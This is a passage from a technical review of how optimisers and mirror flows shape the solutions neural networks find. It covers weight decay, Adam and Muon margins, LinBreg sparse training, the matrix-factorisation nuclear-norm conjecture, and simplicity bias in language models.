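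After weight decay is switched off, α stops shrinking but does not return to its old value. If training then reaches an exact fit, that fit minimises the potential as it stood at the switch. In the running example with α = 1, training without weight decay ends at (0.811, 0.379). Weight decay with λ = 0.1 for 23 units of time lowers the effective α to 0.1, and training without it from then on ends at (0.965, 0.069). Switching it off after 46 units instead gives (0.996, 0.007).

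Keeping λ = 0.1 throughout training leads instead to the lasso solution (0.975, 0), which predicts 1.95 for a target of 2. Switching the penalty off removes this shrinkage while keeping most of the preference for sparsity.

Jacobs and colleagues found the same advantage when recovering a sparse matrix from linear measurements. A model of the form UUᵀ recovered the true matrix after they switched weight decay off. An ordinary linear model with an ℓ1 penalty moved towards the minimum-ℓ2 solution after the switch, because the penalty had not changed the model's geometry.

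They also fine-tuned two trained networks that do not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions. They trained the language model GPT-2 for 500 iterations on a small Shakespeare dataset, turning weight decay off after 200. For this they used LoRA, which adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. They trained the other network, a vision transformer that classifies images, on ImageNet for 300 epochs and turned weight decay off at epoch 150.

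The ratio of a matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is lower when fewer directions dominate the matrix. In both networks, stronger weight decay lowered this ratio for the products of weight matrices, as the theory predicts. At a similar ratio, switching weight decay off improved the vision transformer's validation accuracy by more than one percentage point in some cases.

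Jacobs and colleagues show that in deeper parameterisations of the form u^(2k) − v^(2k) with k > 1, accumulated weight decay narrows the range of solutions training can reach, which can make the original problem harder to solve.

### Adam, sign descent and Muon

Newer optimisers change the geometry more directly. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. Signum instead uses the sign of the momentum, a running average of past gradients. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of the running average of its squared gradient. A weight with a steady gradient therefore moves at nearly the same speed whether that gradient is large or small. Muon takes the momentum for each weight matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, which makes the update equally strong in every direction present in the momentum.

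In the running example, sign descent from zero moves along (1, 1) and, with small enough steps, ends near (0.67, 0.67). Among the exact fits, this one has the smallest ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value of any coefficient). An optimiser biased towards a small ℓ∞ norm spreads the fit over many coefficients instead of selecting a few.

For classifiers, gradient descent tends towards the largest margin relative to the ℓ2 norm. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove similar results for other optimisers, in networks where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Signum and Adam tend towards a large margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm, and Muon towards one relative to the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix, where the spectral norm is a matrix's largest singular value.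 When Muon trains the matrices and Adam the remaining weights, as is common in practice, the relevant norm combines the two.

These theorems apply to continuous-time training with exact gradients and a decaying learning rate, provided that the direction of the weights converges and the margin stays positive. Even then, they prove only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin. In a nonlinear network, a point that satisfies these conditions may not have the largest margin.

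Gronich and Vardi tested the predictions by training networks with one hidden layer to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd. They used ten random seeds and trained until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, Signum and Adam the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The pattern also held for ordinary ReLU units, which the main theorems exclude because their slope jumps at zero.

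### When Muon behaves like gradient descent

Gronich and Vardi's analysis leaves out the small constant that Adam implementations add to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and it assumes that Muon sets the singular values of the momentum matrix to exactly 1. Real implementations only approximate this. They divide the matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant ε, then use Newton–Schulz iteration, which applies a polynomial to the singular values a few times to push them towards 1.

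*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that these details change the solution Muon reaches when training a linear classifier on separable data. As the loss vanishes, the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, so dividing it by its norm plus ε is nearly the same as dividing it by ε. The fixed number of polynomial steps then multiplies all the tiny singular values by roughly the same constant. The update therefore becomes proportional to the gradient, and Muon converges to the same direction as gradient descent, which has the largest margin relative to the Frobenius norm.

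This can take an extremely long time. With the default settings of ε = 10⁻⁷ and five iterations, the constant is about 485/ε, so the approximation becomes accurate only when the singular values of the gradient are well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the version without momentum, with logistic loss and examples of Frobenius norm at most 1, the theorem also limits the step size to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the default ε. Ordinary training may therefore never approach the limit that the theorem identifies.

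Removing ε does not restore the spectral preference. Wu and colleagues use a single example whose feature matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. Maximising the Frobenius margin would give a ratio of 2 between the two diagonal weights, and maximising the spectral margin would give a ratio of 1. With ε = 0, five iterations of Muon's standard polynomial give a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75, which matches neither. In simulations of 500,000 updates with positive ε, the ratio approached 2, and larger ε brought it there sooner.

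More accurate iterations can preserve the spectral preference. Wu and colleagues prove that a different polynomial does this if the number of iterations per update grows logarithmically during training. Their schedule starts with 4 iterations and reaches 63 after 300,000 updates. On five synthetic datasets, each containing twelve 4 × 4 matrices, this version closely followed exact Muon, while a version with three iterations per update favoured the Frobenius margin.

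### Small batches can restore stepwise learning

Small-batch noise can also make Muon's update proportional to the gradient, and it can do so much earlier in training. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, analyse a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. Each singular value θ of the network's overall matrix then approaches its target s independently. Under gradient flow, it follows the logistic equation

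dθ/dt = θ(s − θ)

so strong features appear long before weak ones. Under full-batch Muon without momentum, the equation is

dθ/dt = √θ · sign(s − θ)

All the singular values now grow along the same curve until they reach their targets, so those with smaller targets finish first.

Noise changes the average value of the sign. If a gradient is large compared with the noise, its sign is almost always correct. If it is small, noise often reverses the sign, and the average becomes nearly proportional to the gradient. For strong noise, Jacobs and Burkholz derive

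dθ/dt = √θ(s − θ)

after rescaling time. The table shows when singular values with targets 4 and 1 reach half their final size, starting from 10⁻⁶. Each row has its own unit of time, so only the order and ratio within a row are meaningful.

| Training method | Target 4 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| Full-batch Muon | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Muon with strong noise | 0.9 | 1.8 |

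Noise restores the order but not the long plateaus. Jacobs and Burkholz note that the delays in their small-batch simulations are more pronounced than this equation predicts. They suggest that the mismatch comes from the theory's simplified noise, which has equal strength in every direction and a variance proportional to the loss. In the theory, adding layers also increases the separation between strong and weak features. The result extends beyond Gaussian noise to symmetric distributions with infinite variance.

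The solution at the end of training still differs from gradient flow's. For diagonal networks with D layers and very small, balanced initial weights, Jacobs and Burkholz prove that strongly noisy sign descent, averaged over the noise, minimises Σ|βᵢ|^(1+1/D) among the exact fits. In the running example, this makes the first coefficient 2^D times the second. Two layers give (0.89, 0.22), which is denser than the minimum-ℓ1 fit (1, 0). With 20 layers, the second coefficient is about 0.000001.

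Their experiment with a 20-layer diagonal network agrees with this prediction. Full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss with a dense solution. Small batches, or full batches with added noise, recovered the five nonzero coefficients.

The evidence from trained transformers is less direct. Jacobs and Burkholz trained DeiT-Small, a vision transformer with about 22 million parameters, on ImageNet with Muon. Smaller batches produced weight matrices with lower effective rank, which measures how many directions a matrix uses substantially. In the matrices that determine attention between parts of an image, effective rank was roughly 42% higher with the largest batch than with the smallest.

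The change was much smaller in a language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank from 42,928 to 43,182, or 0.6%. With the learning rate increased in proportion to the batch size, the rise was 0.3%. Both increases were larger than the reported variation between runs, but stepwise learning may not have caused them, because larger batches also mean fewer updates when the number of tokens is fixed.

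## Can the flow be used to train sparse networks?

The optimisers above can favour solutions with a few large coefficients, but they rarely make a weight exactly zero. Linearised Bregman iteration produces exact zeros because it thresholds an accumulated gradient, and its two update steps work for any model with a gradient. *A Bregman Learning Framework for Sparse Neural Networks* (Bungert, Roith and colleagues, 2021) turned it into LinBreg, a training method for neural networks. The aim is a network that needs less memory and computation because most of its weights are zero.

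### LinBreg line by line

LinBreg stores two numbers for each connection, the weight w and an accumulated gradient z. It repeats three lines for each small batch of training examples:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch loss at the current weights.
2. Update z ← z − ηg, where η is the step size.
3. Set w = shrink(z, λ), which moves z towards zero by λ, stopping at zero.

Lines 2 and 3 are linearised Bregman iteration with κ = 1 and a threshold of λ instead of 1. With λ = 0, w equals z and the method is ordinary SGD. A step takes about as long as a step of SGD, because most of the time is spent computing the gradient.

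In linear regression, training can start with every weight at zero. In a network, this would make all the hidden units in a layer behave identically and receive the same updates. Bungert and colleagues therefore make a random 1% of the weights nonzero at the start. They also multiply these weights by 10, which keeps the signals passing through the layers about as strong as in a dense network.

The usual alternative is iterative soft thresholding for the lasso, also known as proximal gradient descent. It keeps no accumulated gradient and repeats

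w ← shrink(w − ηg, ηλ)

Suppose η = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and a weight starts at zero. If its gradient stays at −0.2, the weight becomes nonzero at the first step of proximal gradient descent but only at the sixth step of LinBreg. If its gradient stays at −0.05, the weight remains at zero under proximal gradient descent but becomes nonzero at step 21 of LinBreg.

With small batches, one unusually large gradient can activate a weight under proximal gradient descent, whereas in LinBreg, gradients with opposite signs cancel in z. Bungert and colleagues saw the difference on MNIST, in a network with hidden layers of 200 and 80 units. Proximal gradient descent quickly activated many weights and then gradually removed them, while its validation accuracy oscillated heavily. Under LinBreg, the number of nonzero weights grew gradually. With the largest λ, LinBreg used 10% of the weights, and its validation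 accuracy was at most half a percentage point below the dense network's. A run that matched the dense network's accuracy used 80% of the weights.

AdaBreg changes the second line by applying Adam's scaling to the update of z. The order in which parameters become nonzero therefore depends less on the size of their gradients, and more on how consistent those gradients are, than in an inverse scale space flow.

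LinBreg can also activate whole units if the penalty applies to groups of weights. Bungert and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from MNIST images. It had five hidden layers, each as wide as the input, and started with about eight active units per layer. Training added units but left the middle layer narrowest, a shape that engineers usually choose by hand for this task. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the network reached 0.93, compared with 0.89 for a dense network trained with SGD.

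### How large is the advantage over the lasso?

Bungert and colleagues compared the methods on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. "Thresholded" means they also set small weights to zero after training.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST: weights kept | Fashion-MNIST: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: weights kept | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
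|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, Adam | 100% | 92.1% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Lasso, thresholded | 3.5% | 90.1% | 3.0% | 90.0% |
| LinBreg | 1.9% | 89.2% | 5.5% | 90.9% |
| LinBreg, thresholded | – | – | 3.4% | 90.2% |
| AdaBreg | 2.3% | 90.5% | 14.7% | 92.3% |

The advantage over the lasso is small. On Fashion-MNIST, AdaBreg was 0.4 percentage points more accurate with about a third fewer weights. On CIFAR-10, thresholded LinBreg was 0.2 points more accurate but kept slightly more weights. That difference is 20 of the 10,000 test images, and the comparison doesn't report how much results varied between runs. When the penalty applied to whole convolution filters on Fashion-MNIST, the thresholded lasso was the most accurate sparse method, at 90.3% compared with 89.4% to 89.9% for the Bregman methods.

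The gap to the dense network is also partly due to the choice of optimiser. A dense ResNet-18 reached 93.6% with Adam but only 92.15% with SGD and momentum, and LinBreg is more like the latter.

The methods differ more during training. Before thresholding, 99.7% of the weights in the lasso-trained ResNet-18 were nonzero, compared with 5.5% for LinBreg. A network that is sparse throughout training could need much less computation to train, even if the final result is no better.

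### Making training cheaper

LinBreg achieves only part of this saving, because z has to accumulate gradients even for weights that are zero. A training step consists of a forward pass and two backward calculations, one for the signals between layers and one for the weight gradients. The three take about the same number of operations in dense training. Sparse weights reduce the operations in the forward pass and the signal calculation, but LinBreg still has to compute every weight gradient, so it needs at least a third of the operations of dense training.

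In *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent*, Lunk, Scott and Bungert (2026) avoid most of the remaining computation by freezing the set of nonzero weights. After each full LinBreg step, they take 99 steps that update only the nonzero weights. If 5% of the weights were nonzero throughout, LinBreg would need about 37% of the operations of dense training, and the multilevel version about 5%.

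A weight at zero now gets only one update in every hundred steps, so it needs a lower threshold to become active. To leave about 4% of the weights in ResNet-18 nonzero, Lunk and colleagues used λ = 0.2 for LinBreg and 0.007 for the multilevel version. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, including those for two larger image networks, VGG16 and WideResNet28-10.

| Network and method | Weights kept | Test accuracy | Operations relative to dense training |
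|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, dense | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, LinBreg | 4.0% | 90.4% | 43% |
| ResNet-18, multilevel | 3.9% | 90.2% | 12% |
| VGG16, dense | 100% | 92.0% | 100% |
| VGG16, LinBreg | 8.2% | 90.2% | 47% |
| VGG16, multilevel | 8.7% | 90.7% | 18% |
| WideResNet28-10, dense | 100% | 93.8% | 100% |
| WideResNet28-10, LinBreg | 4.1% | 91.7% | 38% |
| WideResNet28-10, multilevel | 3.4% | 91.7% | 6% |

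Freezing thus saves most of the computation with little or no loss of accuracy. The multilevel method had mixed results against other kinds of sparse training. Training a dense VGG16, removing its smallest weights and fine-tuning the rest gave 91.4% accuracy with 8% of the weights, better than the multilevel method. On WideResNet28-10, the same procedure gave only 90.6% with 4% of the weights.

RigL, an established method that periodically adds the connections with the largest gradients, reached 90.8% accuracy with 5% of the weights in ResNet-18. The multilevel method reached 91.2% from the same type of initial sparsity pattern. When every layer started equally sparse, RigL fell to 88.3% and the multilevel method only to 90.8%. Lunk and colleagues did not include the lasso in the comparison.

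The operation counts are theoretical, because ordinary graphics processors gain little from scattered zeros. On a laptop processor, ten epochs of training with the multilevel method took 49% less time with software designed for sparse layers than with standard PyTorch layers. With the standard layers, the method was slightly slower than SGD.

Special-purpose hardware can exploit sparse connections more easily. In *Linearized Bregman Iterations for Sparse Spiking Neural Networks*, Windhager, Moser and Lunglmayr (2026) apply AdaBreg to networks whose units communicate through brief pulses, which makes them suitable for low-power chips. They tested it on two speech datasets and a version of MNIST that presents the pixels one at a time in shuffled order. AdaBreg roughly halved the number of nonzero weights. Accuracy was 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points below published results for Adam when the learning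 rate followed a schedule, and 1.1 to 1.9 points below without one.

Halving the number of nonzero weights is a modest reduction compared with those in the image networks above. The number also fell during training, so AdaBreg was pruning these networks rather than growing them from a sparse start. Windhager and colleagues did not compare AdaBreg with the lasso or measure how much computation training took.

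### Product weights with a changing potential

Any network can use the product weights of a diagonal linear network. In *Mask in the Mirror*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2024) replace each weight x with a product mw and train both factors. They call this method PILoT. As in a diagonal network, weight decay then moves the potential towards the ℓ1 norm.

PILoT improves on spred, an earlier method that also writes each weight as a product x = mw and uses constant weight decay. Spred starts with m² = w², which makes the learning rate of x equal to 2|x|. A weight therefore slows down as it approaches zero and, under gradient flow, can never change sign. PILoT starts with m² − w² = 1, so the learning rate is √(1 + 4x²), which is 1 at x = 0.

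PILoT also adjusts the weight decay during training. In the first half, the decay grows as long as training accuracy is improving and the weights have not reached a target ℓ1 norm. In the second half, it shrinks so that the penalty no longer keeps the weights from fitting the data. In a test on a diagonal network with 40 examples, 100 inputs and five nonzero coefficients, PILoT recovered the true coefficients, while spred and the lasso did not.

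With the best setting for each method, PILoT was more accurate than spred and the lasso on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, especially when very few weights remained. The results were more mixed on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that scored 77.0% when dense. With about 20% of the weights, PILoT scored 75.6%, spred 72.6% and STR, which learns a threshold for each layer, 76.2%. With about 9% of the weights, PILoT and STR both scored 74.0%.

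Unlike LinBreg, PILoT doubles the number of trained parameters and saves nothing during training. In an earlier measurement, the same products added about 5% to the training time of ResNet-50. *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra parameters by alternating ordinary optimiser steps with mirror steps that have a similar geometry.

Transformers pose another difficulty because they usually need Adam, which tends to spread the fit over many weights. *HORST* (Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz, 2026) first computes an Adam-type update and then multiplies it by √(w² + γ²), where w is the weight and γ is a small constant, so that large weights move faster. The order matters because rescaling the gradient first would not change its sign, and so would have no effect if Adam behaved exactly like sign descent. On vision and language tasks, this combination gave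 more accurate sparse transformers than AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. A separate pruning procedure still set weights to zero.

### What the convergence theory covers

Bungert and colleagues prove that each LinBreg step lowers the expected loss, up to an error caused by batch noise. The loss need not be convex, but its gradient must change at a bounded rate. ReLU networks break this condition because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero.

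Bungert and colleagues' proof that the weights converge requires a strongly convex loss, which has exactly one minimum, but the loss of an overparameterised network has many. The proof also cannot explain why LinBreg finds sparse solutions, because every method that minimises a strongly convex loss ends at the same point. They leave open whether LinBreg selects the minimum closest to the starting point in Bregman distance when a more general loss has several.

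Lunk and colleagues prove, without assuming convexity, that the loss converges to its minimum. They assume that a step of size 1 from any point moves the weights by a Bregman distance at least proportional to the excess loss. This assumption can fail even in linear regression, on the plateaus of an inverse scale space flow. In the earlier example, X is the identity, y = (3, 1, 0.2) and λ = 1. If the weights are (3, 0, 0) and z is zero for the last two, a step of size 1 raises these two values of z to 1 and 0.2. Neither exceeds the threshold, so the weights don't move, although the loss is 0.52. The theorem also assumes exact gradients in the full steps, whereas the experiments used small batches throughout.

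PILoT's mirror flow equation holds for any differentiable loss because each weight has its own pair of factors. Jacobs and Burkholz prove convergence to a minimum for convex losses and some others, provided the total weight decay over training is finite. But their proof that the solution minimises the final potential covers only linear regression, where every gradient lies in the span of the training inputs. In a nonlinear network, the directions of the gradients change with the weights, so the argument does not apply.

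*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, for the kind of nonlinear classifier Gronich and Vardi studied, the hyperbolic entropy leads to fewer active units in a two-layer network than a smoother potential does.

### Selecting from infinitely many hidden units

The problem becomes convex again if the flow selects hidden units instead of training them. A network with one hidden layer computes a sum of terms cσ(a·x + b), where σ is the activation function, such as a ReLU. If the network already contains a unit for every possible a and b, only the output weights c remain to be found, and the predictions are linear in them. Barron functions are the functions that such infinitely wide networks can represent with a finite total weight, where the total weights units with larger a and b more heavily.

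*Learning a Sparse Representation of Barron Functions* (Heeringa, Roith and colleagues, 2023) applies the inverse scale space flow to this problem. A unit can enter the network only when its accumulated gradient reaches 1 + ‖a‖ + |b| in absolute value. Without noise, the excess loss at time t is at most J/t, where J is the total weight of the best solution. This rate does not depend on the number of inputs.

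With noise of size δ in the target function, Heeringa and colleagues prove that the flow moves closer to the noiseless solution as long as their predictions differ by more than δ. Under a further condition on the solution, the Bregman distance between them is at most

(C + δt)²/(2t) + δ²t/8

where C is a constant that depends on the solution. This bound is smallest at t ≈ 0.9C/δ, where it equals about 2.1Cδ. Halving the noise therefore doubles the best stopping time and halves the bound.

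A computer cannot store a unit for every a and b, so the flow has to use a finite grid of values. Heeringa and colleagues prove that the solutions approach the ideal one as the grid becomes finer. But with 20 inputs, a grid with ten values for each parameter needs 10²¹ units, so the approach is practical only if the problem has few inputs or there is a more efficient way to find the next unit.

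## How much carries over to matrix factorisation and nonlinear networks?

When a flow selects from a fixed collection of hidden units, the model is still linear. Ordinary training also changes the hidden units, so the same products of weights affect many predictions. The simplest model with this property is a product of full matrices, and some results for diagonal networks do not hold for it.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

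Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Many matrices agree with the known entries, so researchers usually look for one of low rank. One method is to minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which relates to rank as the ℓ1 norm relates to sparsity. Another is matrix factorisation, which writes the matrix as a product W₂W₁ and trains both factors by gradient descent to fit the known entries.

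In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues observed that matrix factorisation tends to find low-rank solutions when the steps and initial weights are small, even if the factors can represent any matrix. They conjectured that, as the initial weights go to zero, it finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. This conjecture is the matrix version of the ℓ1 result for diagonal networks, and later work proved it in special cases. In 2019 Arora and colleagues found that products of more matrices recovered low-rank matrices more accurately. They conjectured that no norm describes what the method minimises.

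*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) answers the question with a 2 × 2 matrix whose rows are (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the missing entry. The determinant is −1 for every x, so the product of the singular values is always 1. One of them can approach zero only if the other grows without limit.

| Missing entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
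|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Effective rank is a continuous version of rank, computed from the entropy of the singular values. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where the effective rank is largest. The effective rank approaches 1 only as x goes to infinity, so no method can minimise both.

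Whether gradient flow sends x to infinity depends on the sign of the initial determinant. Each singular value of the product matrix changes at a speed proportional to its own size, or to a higher power of it in deeper products, so it never reaches zero and the determinant cannot change sign. If the determinant starts positive, x times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two entries. As the loss vanishes, the product of those two entries approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so x and every norm of the matrix go to infinity. By the time the loss has fallen to 0.00005, the bottom-right entry is at most 0.01 in size and the other two are at least 0.99, so x is larger than 98 in absolute value.

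The theorem holds for products of two or more matrices, provided that their dimensions don't limit the product's rank. It assumes gradient flow from a balanced start, meaning that WᵀW for each factor W equals VVᵀ for the factor V to its right. Under common random initialisations that are symmetric around zero, the determinant is positive with probability one half. Shrinking the initial weights doesn't change its sign, so a smaller start doesn't make the conjecture true.

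The norms are certain to diverge only if the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss reaches zero for two factors whose initial product is a small multiple of the identity matrix. In their experiments with three or more factors, gradient descent also reduced the loss towards zero, and x grew more clearly than with two.

The conjecture also fails when the solutions are finite. If the bottom-right entry is 0.1 instead of 0, the minimum nuclear norm is 2, at x = 0.1. But gradient flow that starts with a positive determinant cannot end at an exact fit with x below 10. At x = 10, the matrix has rank one and a nuclear norm of 10.1.

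### Rank grows in steps

Razin and Cohen suggest thinking of matrix factorisation as minimising rank. This describes only a tendency, because finding the lowest-rank solution can be computationally hard and gradient descent searches only locally. They saw the same tendency in tensor factorisation, which replaces the matrix with an array with more than two indices and corresponds to a certain kind of nonlinear network.

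The low rank comes from the order in which directions grow. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) analyses a two-layer linear network whose weights start at a small size ε. Let s₁, s₂, … be the singular values of the correlation matrix between outputs and inputs, from largest to smallest. While the weights are small, they grow along the kth singular direction in proportion to e^(sₖt). When the component along the top direction reaches a size of about 1, the others have reached at most about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

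With ε = 10⁻⁶ and s₂ a quarter of s₁, the other components have only reached 0.00003, so the weight matrices have almost exactly rank one. The network then approaches a saddle and stays near it until the next direction has grown. If s₂ is 90% of s₁, the other components have already reached about 0.25, and the steps overlap.

Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien describe the steps more precisely for a mirror flow on positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. The potential is the trace of X log X − X, a matrix version of the entropy in their logistic example, and training starts at εI. In the limit of small ε, with time rescaled, the accumulated gradient is a matrix whose eigenvalues all start below zero. When an eigenvalue reaches zero, its eigenvector becomes an available direction. X always minimises the loss over the matrices that use only available directions.

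In a diagonal network's limiting path, the coefficients stay constant between jumps because the available coordinates stay the same. In matrix factorisation, the available directions can rotate. Refitting X removes the gradient within these directions, but not the part that mixes them with unavailable ones. This part gradually rotates the available directions, so X keeps changing while its rank stays the same. If the loss compares every entry of X with a target, the directions do not rotate and X again jumps between constant values.

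Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien also compared their mirror flow with gradient flow on UUᵀ, using the same problem and four random seeds. The rank rose in steps in both, but the intermediate solutions, the order in which eigenvalues appeared and the timing could differ. Diagonal networks are special cases of both mirror flow and matrix factorisation, so a result proved for them may depend on the mirror-flow structure that full matrices lack. This is why the two researchers warn about extrapolating from diagonal networks.

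### When a nonlinear network ignores the potential

In *How to induce regularization in linear models*, Chou, Maly and Stöger (2023) say that a rigorous analysis of implicit bias in general neural networks is beyond current techniques. Existing theorems about mirror flow cover special cases, and their conclusions differ on whether the potential matters.

Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, study regression using a network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units. They apply the same smooth potential to every weight's change from its initial value. For a broad class of potentials, including the hyperbolic entropy, mirror flow learns the same function as gradient flow as n goes to infinity.

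This happens because a wide network needs only tiny changes to each weight. No weight moves by more than a constant divided by √n. Over such a short distance, any potential with positive curvature is nearly quadratic, and a quadratic potential gives gradient flow. For example, with the potential cosh(z) and a weight that moves by 0.01, the quadratic term is 120,000 times larger than the next one.

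For a single input, Liang and Montúfar also describe the learned function. Training adds the curve h that removes the initial errors while minimising

∫ h″(x)²/p(x) dx

plus two terms that mainly control its slope. Here p(x) is the density of the points where the ReLU units initially bend. Simple therefore means having little curvature, especially where few units bend. With 4,860 hidden units, three different potentials produced nearly identical functions, and even the paths of the weights overlapped.

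The potential matters again if it is scaled with the width. Liang and Montúfar multiply each weight's change by the width n before applying the potential, which offsets the shrinking of those changes as the network widens. For units that compute an absolute value instead of a ReLU, the potential then determines whether training tends to produce a few sharp bends or many moderate ones. The weights still barely move, so small weight changes alone do not make all potentials equivalent. The proof requires a large enough quadratic term in the potential, although their experiments suggest that a smaller one also works.

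### When the potential decides the margin

Classification leads to the opposite result in homogeneous networks, the kind Gronich and Vardi studied. In these networks, rescaling all the weights only rescales the output. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* analyses training with an exponential loss after the network has separated the classes. As in logistic regression, the weights then grow without limit and only their direction converges.

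With the hyperbolic entropy, the direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin relative to the ℓ1 norm. With a smoothed version of the ℓp norm raised to the power p, for p ≥ 2, the margin is relative to the ℓp norm. As in Gronich and Vardi's results, meeting these conditions does not guarantee the largest margin.

For two-layer networks, these problems amount to minimising a sum over hidden units. If we rescale each unit so that its input weights have length one in the relevant norm, it contributes its output weight to the power ½ for the hyperbolic entropy and p/2 for the ℓp potentials. One unit with output weight 1 contributes 1 in both cases. Replacing it with four units of weight ¼ raises the total to 2 under the hyperbolic entropy but lowers it to 0.5 for p = 3. The hyperbolic entropy therefore leads to fewer active units.

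As the diagonal network showed, the hyperbolic entropy is nearly quadratic close to zero and nearly proportional to the ℓ1 norm far from it. In very wide regression networks, the weights move too little to leave the quadratic region, while in the homogeneous classifier they eventually grow so large that only the ℓ1 region matters.

Reaching the outer part can take an extremely long time. The guarantee for n weights and L layers applies only after a time of order exp((√λ·n)^L), where λ is the constant that smooths the hyperbolic entropy near zero (α⁴ for a diagonal network). With 1,000 weights, two layers and √λ = 0.01, this is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Setting λ = 1/n² removes the exponential delay.

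*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* reports experiments that agree with this. In a VGG-16 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the potential noticeably changed the distribution of weights only when λ was small. The hyperbolic entropy gave the best validation accuracy, and the network trained with it lost less accuracy when the researchers removed its small weights.

### What nonlinear networks learn first

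Researchers have directly observed that nonlinear networks often fit simple patterns first. But they have measured simplicity in several ways, which *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes as not equivalent.

Kalimeris and colleagues compared networks with linear classifiers. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they found that a linear classifier explains most of a network's predictions early in training, and that the network learns more complex functions later. Other researchers measure simplicity by frequency, meaning how rapidly the output varies as the input changes, and find that networks often learn low frequencies first. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also uses a frequency-based measure, because earlier measures relied on carefully controlled datasets.

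A preference for simple features can conflict with a preference for large margins. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which one input separated the classes with a single threshold and another needed several. The networks relied on the single-threshold input even when the other offered a larger margin. The margin theorems may therefore not predict what a network has learned by the time people stop training it. The result is consistent with those theorems, because they describe the limit of very long training and guarantee only first-order conditions.

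The amount of data also affects which features a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the labels given its predictions. Suppose a simple shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while a more complex feature takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The complex feature gives a shorter total description only with more than 2,250 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as an optimal compressor as the dataset grew. This does not show that a single network learns the features in that order during training.

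For language models, a common measure of simplicity is how much context a prediction needs. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares language models with n-gram models for n from 1 to 5. As training continued, the language models' predictions became more similar to those of higher-order n-gram models. This held for transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and for two other architectures, RWKV and Mamba. The larger models also moved further from the low-order statistics than the smaller ones did.

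*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds a similar order for individual tokens. For each token, it measures the shortest context that gives 90% of the model's full-context performance. Tokens that needed longer contexts were learned later on average, and the trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context.

Simple statistics learned early can also mislead a model. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) discusses the grammatical sentence "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". The ungrammatical sentence looks far more likely if judged only by pairs of neighbouring words. The paper hypothesises that a model that learns such statistics early can keep the resulting errors for the rest of training. If so, learning simple patterns first would harm the final model as well as the early one.

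Not every experiment supports an order from local to general patterns. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), transformers trained on a small artificial language learned broad word categories before the narrower ones inside them. Early in training, they systematically predicted sequences absent from the training data. Broad categories are simpler in that they make fewer distinctions, but learning them first is different from learning short word sequences first.

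### One account for several architectures

Zhang and colleagues propose the number of units a network effectively uses as a measure that applies to several architectures. This is the rank of a linear network, the number of kinks in the output of a ReLU network with one input, and the number of filters in a convolutional network or heads in an attention-based one.

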